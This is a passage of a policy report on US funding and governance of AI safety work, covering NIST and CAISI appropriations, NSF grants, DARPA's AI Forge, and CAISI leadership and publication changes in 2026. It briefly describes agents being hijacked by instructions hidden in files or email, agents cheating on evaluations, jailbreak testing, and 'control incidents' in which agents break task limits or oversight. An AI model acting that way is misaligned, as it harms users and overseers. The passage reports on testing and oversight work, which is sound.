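| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 0 | 175.0 |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Construction, NIST's own facilities | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Construction earmarks | 257.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,847.1** | **853.9** | **1,299.8** |

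As in 2025, House appropriators protected the manufacturing partnership but not the laboratories, and this time they gave the laboratories $3.8 million less than the President requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats pointed out that the laboratory figure was $119 million below the FY2026 level. McKenzie put the bill's total for NIST at around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million, which is correct if earmarks are excluded.

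The whole CJS bill was $670 million smaller than the previous year's, according to the House Appropriations Committee. Rosa DeLauro said the bill "weakens our scientific competitiveness by cutting billions of dollars from scientific research". Her criticism also covered the cuts to NASA and NSF, which were far larger in dollars than NIST's.

The amount the House committee would give CAISI is unconfirmed. It would normally be in House Report 119-652, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). NIST's June slides compare the House bill with the request account by account, but neither the slides nor McKenzie's article gives a House figure for CAISI.

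Under the House's laboratory total, every dollar added for CAISI would come out of NIST's other laboratory programs. If the committee gave CAISI the full $27 million, those programs would have $698.4 million left, about 16 percent less than in FY2026. If it held CAISI at $10 million, they would have $715.4 million, so most NIST scientists would face a deep cut either way.

### The Senate draft

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its proposal on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year and after the midterm elections, without announcing a vote. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) is marked as a draft "in preparation for markup", the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. The draft is dated June, with the day left blank, so the committee probably meant to act before the summer recess.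 It shows what the committee's leaders want, but it has less standing than the bill the House committee approved in May.

The Senate bill provides "$1.1 billion" for NIST, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority. The summary does not indicate whether this includes earmarks. If it does, NIST's own programs would receive less than $1.1 billion, possibly much less. If it does not, the Senate would cut NIST from the $1,183.9 million enacted for FY2026, but by less than the House, whose bill provides $1,025.2 million.

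Even on that second reading, the amount for the laboratories is uncertain. The total is rounded, so if the Senate kept the two manufacturing programs at $212.0 million and gave NIST's buildings between $87.8 million and $128.0 million, the laboratories could receive about $710 million to $850 million. That range runs from below the President's request to slightly above the FY2026 level.

The Senate's amount for CAISI is unconfirmed as well. Republicans mention AI in the summary only as one of the fields in which NIST and NSF should keep the country ahead. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* likewise opens by giving competitiveness as the reason for funding AI research. A year earlier, the committee wrote a detailed directive on testing for catastrophic harm and provided $6 million, so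 even strong language about testing would not reliably indicate the amount.

The summary is more specific about export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security would receive $414.2 million, up from $235 million in FY2026. That increase of about $179 million is 11 times what the White House requested for CAISI's expansion.

### The stopgap and the change of majority

Congress didn't finish any version of the CJS bill by 1 October. In July, the House passed a stopgap that would have lasted until 4 December, according to CBS News' *House passes short-term bill to punt government funding fight past midterm elections* (2026). It passed another on 1 September, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026). This second continuing resolution now funds the government until 11 December 2026, so as of 6 December, Congress has five days to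 replace or extend it.

Another extension is the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, said in November that he had heard nobody talk about finishing the regular bills, only about a stopgap "until sometime in February or March". Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that the White House had suggested 31 March and that some Democrats preferred February.

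Each extension postpones CAISI's expansion and keeps the FY2026 ceiling in place. The period to 11 December is about a fifth of the fiscal year, so CAISI would have about $2.2 million for it under an $11 million annual budget, compared with $5.3 million at the requested level. It can keep testing models but has no new money for the 34 positions.

A stopgap to 31 March would take up the first half of the fiscal year. Even if Congress then approved the whole increase and CAISI filled every position on 1 April, the new staff would do 17 person-years of work in FY2027, not the 25 in NIST's plan. Federal hiring is rarely that fast, so the real number would be lower. The target of eight reports would also be hard to meet. NIST could keep unspent money for the following year, so a late increase would still be useful, but AI models would have advanced in the meantime.

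Congress could avoid the delay by writing an exception for CAISI into the next stopgap. The White House has already sent a list of requests to attach to that bill. Trapnell names requests for defense, the Golden Dome missile shield and fighting wildfires, along with unspecified "other priorities". If CAISI is not among them, the administration will not have treated the expansion it requested in April as urgent in December.

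Kalra (2026), in *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms*, wrote in September that a broader budget deal would probably depend on the election results. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers and will take control in January 2027. If a stopgap lasted into February or March, the new Congress would finish the FY2027 negotiations. DeLauro, who voted against the House Appropriations Committee's current bill, would be in line to lead the committee.

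That should help NIST's laboratories, because the House would no longer start from House Republicans' figure of $725.4 million, a cut that Democrats have objected to in particular. It should also make the manufacturing partnership even less likely to end, as both parties have already refused twice to end it. Republicans would keep some influence, because Senate rules normally require 60 votes to end debate on a spending bill and the President can veto it.

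The effect on CAISI is less certain. Democrats have defended NIST mostly as a source of research and manufacturing jobs, not for its AI testing. They may also dislike paying for evaluations tied to "American values" as this administration would define them. But the increase is one of the few items at NIST that the White House wants and Democrats have no strong reason to oppose. Members of both parties on the House Science Committee voted in June to authorize $20 million a year for the center, and the bill's sponsor sought $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the laboratories stayed at $843.9 million, giving CAISI $16.1 million more would take about 2 percent from the other programs, which would be much easier to accept than the trade in the House bill.

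If the two sides fail to agree, Congress could also extend the stopgap for the whole year, as it did in FY2025. NIST's laboratories would then keep $114.7 million more than the President requested for them, while CAISI would remain at its $10 million ceiling.

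## The National Science Foundation and university research on AI safety

The White House sought a much larger cut at NSF than at NIST. Its FY2026 and FY2027 requests each proposed cutting NSF's existing budget by more than half, or nearly $5 billion. Congress rejected the first cut and has not decided on the second. The table shows NSF funding in both budgets, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year and stage | Amount | Change from the year before |
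|---|---:|---:|
| FY2025, enacted | 9,060.0 | 0% |
| FY2025, available to spend | 8,826.0 | −2.6% |
| FY2026, request | 3,903.2 | −55.8% |
| FY2026, Senate committee bill | about 9,000 | +2% |
| FY2026, enacted | 8,750.0 | −0.9% |
| FY2027, request | 3,963.2 | −54.7% |
| FY2027, House committee bill | about 7,000 | −20% |
| FY2027, Senate draft | about 8,800 | +1% |

The FY2026 percentages are measured against what NSF had available in FY2025, which was less than Congress had enacted. Congress had labeled $234.0 million for building research facilities as emergency funding, and President Trump canceled it after determining that the money was not for emergency needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. NSF still planned to spend $23.4 million on construction that year. It probably moved that money from its research and education funds,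 which fell short of their appropriation by exactly the same amount.

For FY2026, Congress gave NSF's main research account, which funds grants, $7,176.5 million, the same as in the two previous years. It cut funding for education programs by a fifth. The account that pays NSF's staff, who run the grant competitions and manage the awards, also fell by a fifth, from $448.0 million to $355.0 million, the amount the President had requested.

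Congress has not settled NSF's FY2027 funding, and the current stopgap funds the agency at roughly the FY2026 rate. Even the Senate's figure is less than half of the $18.9 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act authorized for the year. The President's request also includes $900 million for an Antarctic research ship, more than it includes for all AI research. The table omits the ship because the White House wants Congress to fund it outside the yearly spending bills.

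### Whether AI was spared

The White House had promised in May 2025 to maintain AI research while it cut other science. The promise is easier to check at NSF than at NIST, because NSF published a total for AI in both requests:

| | FY2024 plan | FY2025 plan | FY2026 request | FY2027 request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI funding, in millions of dollars | 635.7 | 965.2 | 655.2 | 655.2 |
| Share of NSF's budget | 7% | 11% | 17% | 17% |

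NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of the FY2026 request, presented $655.2 million as a 3 percent increase over the FY2024 plan, the latest comparison then available. On those figures, the White House had kept its promise. A year later, NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requested the same amount, to the nearest $10,000. By then NSF had planned $965.2 million for AI in FY2025, so the request was a cut of $310.0 million, or 32 percent, from that plan.

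The size of that cut is uncertain. NSF's planned AI funding rose by 52 percent between FY2024 and FY2025, although its total budget fell slightly, and NSF does not explain the increase. It may have moved money into AI, or it may have counted more of its existing work as AI after the administration made AI a priority. The FY2027 request uses a broad definition that includes "machine learning, autonomy, and related foci", and NSF warns that the AI total can overlap with other topics. Its website gives a different figure, "over $700 million each year", on a page now called NSF's *Super Intelligence* because a September 2026 executive order directed agencies to use that term.

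The request would cut AI funding by a smaller share than NSF's other priorities. Funding for quantum research would fall by 37 percent from the FY2025 plan, biotechnology by 40 percent, and advanced materials and manufacturing by 70 percent. All NSF funding outside the AI total would fall by 58 percent.

NSF has left its AI funding figure for FY2026 as "TBD". That is the only one of the three years for which Congress passed a new Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) bill. The 32 percent cut is a proposal, and Congress kept the research account level in the meantime. AI funding could still change, though, because NSF decides how to divide most of that account.

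The FY2026 request would also have shifted NSF's AI funding away from computer science. It would have cut AI funding in the computing directorate by 17 percent, from $342.2 million to $284.5 million, while raising it in biology from $20.0 million to $50.0 million and in the geosciences from about $2 million to $24 million. Biologists and geoscientists mostly use AI as a tool. Research on why a model fails, or how to keep it under control, belongs mainly to computer science, so it could have lost money even as total AI funding rose.

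NSF did not publish this breakdown for FY2027, but it proposed to cut the whole computing directorate by 63 percent, to $346.3 million. If the directorate kept $284.5 million for AI, only $61.7 million would remain for everything else. NSF also plans to spend $96.2 million of the directorate's budget on research infrastructure, so the directorate's AI funding would have to fall again unless NSF counts some of that infrastructure as AI.

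The one change in favor of safety research between the two requests was in the list of AI subjects NSF would support. The FY2026 list included "explainability and robustness", which the FY2027 list replaced with "interpretability, control and robustness", following the wording of the Action Plan. The phrase is one of about a dozen items, alongside computer vision and robotics, and NSF attached no sum to it. The AI total stayed the same.

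### How a protected subject can shrink

NSF estimates that under the FY2027 request it would fund 7 percent of research grant proposals, down from 18 percent in its FY2025 plan. It expects proposals to fall slightly, from 32,200 to 31,100, and awards to fall from 5,800 to 2,100. The House Science Committee applied the 7 and 18 percent rates to all competitive awards, but NSF reports them for research grants alone. For all competitive awards, including fellowships and equipment, the rate would fall from 19 to 8 percent.

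NSF gives no separate rate for AI proposals, which would presumably do better than average. But several features of its budget would make it hard to protect AI safety research from a cut of this size.

General NSF programs in computing or mathematics fund much of this research, rather than a program for AI safety. NSF might count such a project as AI after funding it, but the proposal must first win funding from a program that the budget request would cut by well over half. Funding would fall by 67 percent for the mathematical and physical sciences and by 75 percent for engineering.

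Besides research projects, the AI total also includes money for school and workforce education, shared computing for researchers, automated laboratories and datasets for the Genesis Mission. NSF could hold the total at $655.2 million and still spend less on research into how models work if more of the money went to those other purposes. NSF has already committed some of each year's money to existing grants and centers, which leaves a shrinking agency little for new ideas.

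There would also be fewer people to do the research. NSF expects its awards to support 13,000 graduate students in FY2027, down from 40,200, and 1,000 postdoctoral researchers, down from 4,500. CyberCorps, which trains cybersecurity professionals, would lose 70 percent of its funding, even though the administration wants CAISI to hire specialists in offensive cyber work.

Research on how people behave around AI, such as when they trust a wrong answer or fall for manipulation, would be especially at risk under the FY2027 request. The FY2026 request proposed raising AI funding in the social and behavioral sciences directorate from $12.4 million to $15.0 million. The FY2027 request would close the directorate and transfer only the continuing grants that match the administration's priorities, such as those in behavioral and cognitive science.

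Concentrating the money in fewer grants would raise the average research grant from $192,400 to $218,800 a year and make it last slightly longer, which could suit AI research that needs expensive computing. But NSF was already turning away good work in 2021, when its former director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, testified that it could fund only half of what deserved support. At a 7 percent funding rate, reviewers would have to reject most of the proposals they considered excellent, and a new line of safety research with few results might have trouble competing.

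### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's clearest example of an AI safety program predates the Trump administration's cuts. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for research on AI systems whose safety can be established with high confidence. In addition to accuracy, NSF wanted systems that withstand extreme events and ways to monitor them for unusual and unsafe behavior.

NSF ran the program with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to researchers, and classed the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards. These were divided among 11 projects, according to Cooper (2024), so the average was about $1 million per project. If the whole $5 million went to these projects, one private funder paid for almost half of the government's most visible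 grant program on AI safety.

The awards were small for NSF, equaling at most 1.7 percent of its planned AI funding for FY2024. That figure assumes that NSF charged the full amount to that year and that private donors contributed none of it. Some of the research also involved systems unlike frontier models. One project, with an award of up to $400,000, tests its methods on small self-driving cars, and techniques for making those cars safe may not carry over to large language models. GrantEngine, a commercial grant database, lists Open Philanthropy as a co-funder of the award.

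The last deadline for proposals was 16 January 2024, and NSF now lists the program as archived. Researchers can no longer apply, although projects with time left on their grants may continue. The deadline passed a year before President Trump returned to office, so the budget cuts of 2025 did not cause the gap that followed. But his administration did not reopen the program after the Action Plan called for research on much the same problems.

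### AI Forge

DARPA now leads AI Forge, the program on interpretability, control and robustness that the Action Plan called for. DARPA (2026) cites the plan as the basis for the program and says it will focus on long-term problems specific to national security and avoid duplicating commercial research. The agency also hopes to encourage AI companies to invest in the same research.

In June 2026, eleven months after the Action Plan, DARPA released a report setting out the 15 most important research problems and asked universities what they could contribute. Eight frontier AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the military and intelligence agencies helped write the report, according to a letter from DARPA's program manager (Marge, 2026, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). Universities sent nearly 130 responses (DARPA, *AI Forge*), so a lack of interested researchers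 is unlikely to hold the program back.

The program's definition of "AI control" addresses frontier risk unusually directly. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, the term covers evidence that today's models behave reliably and "essential groundwork for maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". NSF and DARPA have thus made loss of control a subject for research grants, although the administration's earlier lists of risks left it out.

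NSF's *AI Forge* describes a forum of companies, universities and agencies that will choose and fund the projects, but it gives no total budget and no NSF share. Marge expected projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. GovSignals, which runs the program's website, says in *About AI Forge* that the first cycle had a "total budget cap" of $1.5 million. This is probably a limit for each project, because the figure appears in an answer about what a project's budget may include. The cap doesn't include cloud computing. If the first cycle funded ten projects at that limit, it would cost $15 million before computing, more than all the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards combined.

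As of the end of August 2026, public records did not show that any of that money had reached a university or paid for any research. GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and its *AI Forge Research Forum* showed the first cycle as closed, with no date for the next. DARPA's page from October mentions the universities' responses but no awards. A delay of a few months is normal, because teams must first submit a summary, present their idea in person or online, and negotiate a contract. GovSignals expects new calls about every six months. The program has still moved much further than most of the Action Plan's other tasks on frontier risk.

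Its rules will also shape what kind of safety research it supports. Each university may submit one proposal per cycle, and only American citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Teams have 12 months to produce something they can demonstrate. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, all of them defense or intelligence bodies except NSF and CAISI. These sponsors have good reason to want reliable models soon, and a one-year project that makes a current model more predictable will be easier to demonstrate than groundwork for controlling a future one. In NSF's announcement, Erwin Gianchandani, the assistant director responsible for technology and partnerships, said the benefits would go first to national security "and, ultimately, all Americans".

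AI Forge expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses, so an AI company or a safety researcher abroad could use a method developed for the military.

NSF also funds large AI projects through its National AI Research Institutes, university-led centers it has supported since FY2019. The FY2027 budget request would continue them as part of almost $200 million for research centers of all kinds. New money would go to AI for science and to the overlap between AI and quantum technology, neither of which is a safety subject. NSF also promises secure test beds for designing and evaluating AI, a task from the Action Plan, but the request doesn't specify how much it would spend on them.

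### What NSF awarded and what it halted

Congress kept NSF's research account level in FY2025, yet NSF made fewer grants. The American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE 2026) counts 8,377 awards that year, a decrease of 21 percent. The lost construction money cannot explain a drop of that size, since it was less than 3 percent of the budget and paid for facilities. The President's proposed cut for FY2026 cannot explain it either, because it never became law.

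Axios reported in May 2025 that NSF had also been forced to halt some existing grants because they conflicted with President Trump's executive orders. Panchanathan had just resigned as director, and the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office, was scrutinizing the agency.

No direct effect on AI safety projects has been confirmed. Technical work on robustness or interpretability does not obviously conflict with the President's orders, and the Action Plan later endorsed both subjects. GrantEngine lists an end date of July 2027 for the self-driving car project, which suggests that at least one award with private safety funding survived. Research on bias or other social harms of AI was probably at greater risk, given the administration's hostility to those subjects. The halts may also have affected safety researchers whose grants were secure, because a professor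 who hires a doctoral student for five years needs to trust that the government will keep paying.

An executive order of 7 August 2025 requires senior political appointees to review discretionary awards and favors institutions that charge less for overhead. An AI safety proposal now has to satisfy scientific reviewers and then a political appointee. This could help a project that cites the Action Plan and hurt one whose results might embarrass an American AI company or support new regulation.

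New programs compete for the same flat budget. In 2026 NSF launched X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative for large research bets, according to *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026). That is about a fifth of NSF's main research account for one year, though NSF will presumably spread the money over several years. X-Labs could fund a team working on AI safety, but any money it draws from the main research account would leave less for the ordinary grants most researchers apply for.

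### The dismissal of the National Science Board

On 25 April 2026, President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, NSF's governing body. Two other seats were already vacant. By law, the board and the director are both part of the foundation. The board sets NSF policy, approves major awards, oversees large facilities and holds at least four public meetings a year. As of 7 July, every seat was still vacant, according to the House Science Committee.

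The dismissal would affect AI safety research through larger decisions about NSF's future, since it did not cancel any grant and a typical AI safety project is too small to count as a major award. At the time, NSF was proposing to close a directorate, move money into White House priorities and cut its new research grants by almost two-thirds. Scientists on the board could have questioned those plans in public, from inside the agency. Congress can still reject them, as it did for FY2026, but it votes on budgets once a year and rarely decides which research questions NSF should fund.

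Three weeks before the dismissals, NSF had asked Congress for $3.1 million to run the board in FY2027, 40 percent less than before. NSF wrote in the request that this sum would be enough to "ensure its independence".

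## The testing center in 2026: staff, leadership and control

CAISI's funding ceiling has stood at $10 million a year since 2024, but its leadership and oversight were unsettled in 2026. Four people ran the center between February and July, and the White House paused the center's public reports on AI models. In October, the administration planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to White House advisers instead of the Commerce Department.

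Decisions like these can reveal more about the administration's commitment than an appropriation does. The President and Congress settle a spending bill by bargaining over many unrelated items, but the administration alone decides who leads CAISI and what it may publish, and each decision costs little money. An appropriation is also more likely to produce useful tests if the center has people who can design them, if those people can report unwelcome results, and if outsiders can check those results.

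### How many people work there

There is no reliable series of headcounts for CAISI. NIST's count of 81 positions in FY2025 covers all of its AI work, and the center employs only some of those people. A rough estimate can be made from the FY2027 request, which budgets $5.1 million in pay and benefits for the equivalent of 25 full-year employees, or about $204,000 each. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 49 people if the center bought nothing else, or about 16 if it spent about a third of its money on pay, as NIST plans to do with the requested increase. Even if the center already had 49 people, the 34 positions in the request would expand its staff by more than two-thirds.

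The center may have had more than $10 million to spend. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, estimates the center's funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of the $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund. NIST appears to have received that award in FY2024 and FY2025, so the estimate is right only if the center was still spending the money in 2026. The article also calls the award a loan, whereas GSA announced it as an investment. If NIST has to repay it, the center may have less to spend in later years than its budgets show.

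Transformer describes the center's staff as small but among the strongest technical teams in Washington. The center's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. The center has also lost people, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that doesn't say how many. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited outside experts to join as federal employees or guest researchers, and in March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how to speed up the recruitment of "talented AI researchers".

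### What the center borrows

CAISI depends on AI companies for the models it tests. Slides from NIST (2026), presented to the committee in March, list three agreements with frontier labs, presumably including the earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under such agreements, the companies give the center access to models before and after release. They also waive the terms of service that forbid testers to "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it to ignore its safeguards. In return, CAISI shares its results with them confidentially so they can improve those safeguards. The agreements are voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could stop cooperating.

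Research organizations supply private benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and data on how AI is spreading. NIST lists RAND, Carnegie Mellon University, METR (which evaluates AI agents) and SecureBio (which works on biological threats) among its partners.

CAISI gets expertise on weapons and cyberattacks from other agencies. It chairs a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose other members are the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. NIST does not report how many people or hours these agencies contribute, so outsiders cannot estimate the value of their help.

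CAISI staff also help the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, evaluate the AI models it offers to federal offices. They provide tools and advice under a March 2026 agreement described in GSA's *GSA and NIST Partner to Boost AI Evaluation Science in Federal Procurement*. This work may improve federal purchasing, but it takes time from the same few specialists who test for severe risks.

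### What it produced

Some of CAISI's most detailed public work concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a file or email the agent reads. To test for this, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Fixed tests often make a model look safer than it is against an attacker who adapts, so CAISI then built a system that automatically searches for attacks and improves them over successive rounds. CAISI used the system to compare American and Chinese models and found the Chinese ones much more vulnerable.

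The center also published research on how AI agents cheat on evaluations, and papers on the statistics of testing and on monitoring models after release. It accepted comments on its draft guidelines for automated evaluations until the end of March. These publications help anyone who tests models, including the companies.

CAISI has published much less on whether American models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. NIST told its committee that the center tests for all three and passes the findings to national security agencies. But the models named in the center's public assessments since its 2025 renaming are Chinese. They include several DeepSeek models, assessed in September 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, assessed in May 2026. Secrecy is reasonable for some of these tests, since a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker, but it also prevents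 outsiders from judging how thoroughly the center tests the models most Americans use.

According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This does not prove that CAISI found none, because the companies may have left out findings it gave them in confidence.

### Whether the 2026 money arrived on time

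President Trump signed the FY2026 appropriation on 23 January, and NIST's plan for spending it was due 45 days later, on 9 March. On 27 March, NIST was still waiting for the executive branch to approve the plan, according to minutes from NIST (2026). By then the plan was 18 days late, and almost half the fiscal year had passed.

The review may have lasted much longer. A timeline in the budget slides that NIST presented on 16 June still includes the entry "FY 2026 Spend Plan under Executive Branch review". NIST had updated other parts of the timeline since March (for instance, it no longer marked the President's FY2027 request as an estimate), which suggests the review was still going on. But the timeline shows past steps as well as current ones, so the entry may only mark when the review took place. The date NIST received approval is not public.

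CAISI kept working during the delay. It signed its agreement with GSA in March, while the plan was under review, and evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The money was not at risk, because NIST can carry it into the next year. The delay more likely affected new commitments, since a manager who does not know the center's final share for the year has reason to put off hiring or signing a large contract.

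In its March budget slides, NIST said it would protect critical and emerging technologies, which include AI, from the $13.3 million cut to its laboratories by spreading the cut across its other work. It has not yet reported how much it obligated for CAISI in FY2026. That figure may appear in the FY2028 budget justification, expected in early 2027.

### Two directors in four months

Austin Mayron was CAISI's acting director in February 2026, according to a NIST meeting agenda (2026). In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns after four days.

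Accounts of the removal differ. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described a change of plan and corrected an earlier statement that Burns would leave the center. He may therefore have lost the directorship but kept a job there, at least initially.

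The administration's quarrel with Anthropic explains the decision better than a general objection to letting a company's former employee direct tests of its models. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". There is a reasonable case for the general objection, but the administration did not apply it consistently, since Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, remained in charge of AI safety.

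Chris Fall took over later in April. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month, the department removed the section of its website describing the agreements and gave no reason, according to Transformer. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models, so the agreements may well have survived.

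Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary and expected to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director of CAISI. Sixteen weeks later, in early November, CAISI still had no permanent director, and Raman was running both it and NIST.

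Going by the department's own account, the gap after Fall's departure cannot have been planned, even if the departure was. The vacancy also made it harder to prepare for the requested expansion, because a new director would normally want a say in choosing the senior staff, and good candidates would want to know whom they would work for.

### The pause on public reports

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It invites companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. It also directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The NSA director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

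A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Concern was growing at the time that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

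The pause is consistent with taking frontier risk seriously, because a government that considers a model dangerous has good reason to keep some findings secret. But that doesn't require a general pause, since CAISI could publish its methods and an overall result while withholding details that would help an attacker.

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and OSTP director Michael Kratsios to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported NSA's part in the testing and wanted NSA and the center to work together. He argued for publication mostly on commercial grounds, saying that open findings help American researchers and developers and that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

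The center soon published again, releasing an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July (NIST, 2026). ABC News's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. NIST's list of the center's news also includes, after that date, joint work with the British institute and an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

Both models named in these later items are Chinese. Either officials exempted foreign models from the pause, or they lifted it without saying so and CAISI went back to saying little publicly about individual American models. Either way, the public learns more about the risks of foreign models than about those of American ones, which are generally more capable.

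ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but Budd's letter shows that at least one senator had raised the matter in June. By August, OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. The company had commercial reasons to want this, but it was also asking for more funding for a center that examines OpenAI's own products.

### How much influence the tests had

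In a dispute over Anthropic's models that summer, the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model concerned only days earlier, and that Fall received a briefing on its abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the President, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little effect on the decision.

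No law requires federal officials or AI companies to act on CAISI's findings. A larger appropriation could have paid for more staff to test the models faster or more thoroughly, but it would not have given the center a formal role in the decision. Direct access to the White House might give it that role.

### A new name and a White House reporting line

President Trump ordered agencies in September to use the term "Super Intelligence" and then announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follow those Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI"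 in place of "AI", and give the center no new power to require tests.

The planned change in who the center's senior officials report to could matter more. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration would move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

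According to a Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier. That was around April, when Fall replaced Burns as director. If the account is right, the White House helped run CAISI for most of the year, and the October plan made an existing arrangement more visible. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

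The center's work continued under the new name. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with NSA and CISA (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. They include technical controls, monitoring, shutting down an agent, checking that it is contained before restarting it, and notifying the government.

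The guidance covers loss of human control, which Lutnick's list of risks left out. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, an agent takes significant actions that break the limits on its task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. They do not require companies to report such incidents. President Trump had asked AI companies in September for "tremendous self-policing". According to ABC News, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance with the voluntary pact he proposed.

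On 24 November the center published a draft on measuring "uplift", the extent to which AI helps people do something they could not do as well without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Measuring uplift is central to judging whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build.

### More influence or less independence

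Critics of the White House arrangement told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts serve the public best in such institutions. Other people expected the center to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

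There is more evidence for the critics' fear that the center would be muted than for their fear that its findings would be altered. Cairncross, one of the officials chosen to oversee the center, had already helped to pause its reports, but there is no public evidence that anyone altered a finding. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release, and that its overall abilities were level with those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before. An office that wrote only what suited the administration would have had reason to play down both results. Still, a candid report on a Chinese company is a weak test of whether the center could criticize an American company with friends in the White House.

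It is reasonable to hope for more influence, given how little CAISI's tests mattered in the dispute over Mythos. The evidence on funding is weaker. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Kratsios told lawmakers the center would benefit from more resources. The White House requested the $16.1 million increase in April, six months before the October plan, so the request cannot be a result of the plan. The FY2028 request will be the first regular one since the plan became public.

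Three senior people are a large loss for an office of perhaps a few dozen. The move could also make it harder to tell what the center's budget pays for. Neither Reuters nor ABC News reported who would pay the three people's salaries. If NIST did, some of the money that Congress provided for AI research, standards and testing would pay for advice to the White House.

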